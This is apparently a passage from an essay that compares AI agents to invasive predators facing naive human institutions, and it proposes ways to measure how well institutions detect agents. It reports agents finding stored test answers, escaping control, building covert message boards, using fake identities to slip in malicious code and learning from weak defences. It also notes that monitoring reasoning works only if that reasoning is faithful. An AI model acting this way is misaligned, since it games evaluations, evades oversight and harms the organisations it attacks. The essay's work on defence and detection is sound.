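Foxes and bandicoots were equally new to each other. AI agents are different, because developers train the models behind them on huge quantities of human writing, including security manuals, news reports and accounts of old frauds. An agent may therefore start out with a great deal of information about human institutions, while those institutions have had very little time to learn about agents. In July, for example, the models correctly identified Hugging Face as the place that stored the answers to their test (Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*).

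People have advantages too. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators can read it, whereas a bandicoot has no such access to a fox's plans. OpenAI intends to monitor this reasoning more closely, although monitoring helps only if the text reflects what the agent goes on to do. Agents can also misjudge people, much as New Jersey's shore crabs kept moving around near a predator that hunts by sight. The fake identities, for example, did not get the malicious code past the maintainer.

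Speed is the harder problem, because a new law can take years and a new office procedure months, while OpenAI's repair in July held for about a day once the tests resumed. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares agents to bacteria, which can pass antibiotic resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species. Agents can similarly pass on a useful strategy in a file or a piece of code, even if they run on unrelated models. The paper also warns that weak defences are dangerous because agents learn from getting past them, and adds that agents, unlike bacteria, can plan ahead.

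Conservationists put a few cats in with bettongs so that the prey would learn. A weak test environment may do the reverse and train the agents, which are the predators in this comparison. In a possible example from OpenAI's report, the agents that built a second message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. This does not prove that the training taught them to build it.

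Preparation can also give false reassurance if people test too few agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a model from population ecology in which members of a group help one another, so a large group grows while a small group of identical members dwindles. If agents behave like that, a safe result with ten of them is weak evidence that ten thousand would be safe. The model is deliberately simple and is not meant to predict real numbers, but Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July.

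Defenders can also speed up, as Hugging Face did when it used AI against the attack, but an institution can't do so while it still relies on a monthly committee.

### What can a handful of incidents tell us?

These cases are a biased sample because people can only report the agents that somebody noticed, so institutions at level 1 are missing almost by definition. The Swarmchasers expect "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet", and nobody knows what fraction of incidents has been found. Studies of surviving Australian mammals have a similar gap, since the most naive species may have died out before anybody tested them.

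The victims are not typical either. Hugging Face is a technology company with hundreds of employees and a dedicated security team. A small hospital might have taken much longer to notice the same attack. Several of the agents were being tested with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so they may not have behaved as products on sale would.

Disclosure dates are a poor measure of how quickly people recognize a novel agent. The public learned about the wiki months after the agents arrived, but part of that delay came from OpenAI's decision to keep quiet. A useful record would give separate dates for when an agent became active and when people noticed it, correctly identified it, stopped it and told others. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to investigate or at least review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

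To show that institutions are naive toward AI agents, researchers would have to find that institutions respond worse to an agent than to a familiar intruder. Even a complete log would not provide that comparison. Researchers could recruit organisations that agree to surprise tests on copies of their systems. Each organisation would face a team of human testers, a group of AI agents with the same goal as the testers, and some harmless automated traffic. The researchers would record how long staff took to notice each one, what they took it for, and how much damage it did before they noticed it.

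If staff typically noticed the human testers after two days and the agents after ten (these figures are invented), that would suggest naivety. If they took ten days to notice either, their security would be weak in general. The researchers could also slow some agents down to human speed. If staff caught those agents as quickly as they caught people, the problem would be speed rather than unfamiliarity. To see whether experience helps, the researchers could repeat the tests in organisations that had practised against agents and in others that had not.

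Finding out how many agents go unnoticed calls for a different method, which ecologists already use to count animals they cannot see. Two teams would search the internet independently for unauthorised groups of agents. If one team finds n₁ groups, the other finds n₂, and m groups appear on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If the teams find 20 and 15 groups and five are on both lists, the estimate is 60. Together they would have found 30, so about half would still be undiscovered. The formula assumes that every group is equally easy to find. In practice both teams would tend to find the noisiest ones, which would make the overlap, m, too large and the estimate too low.
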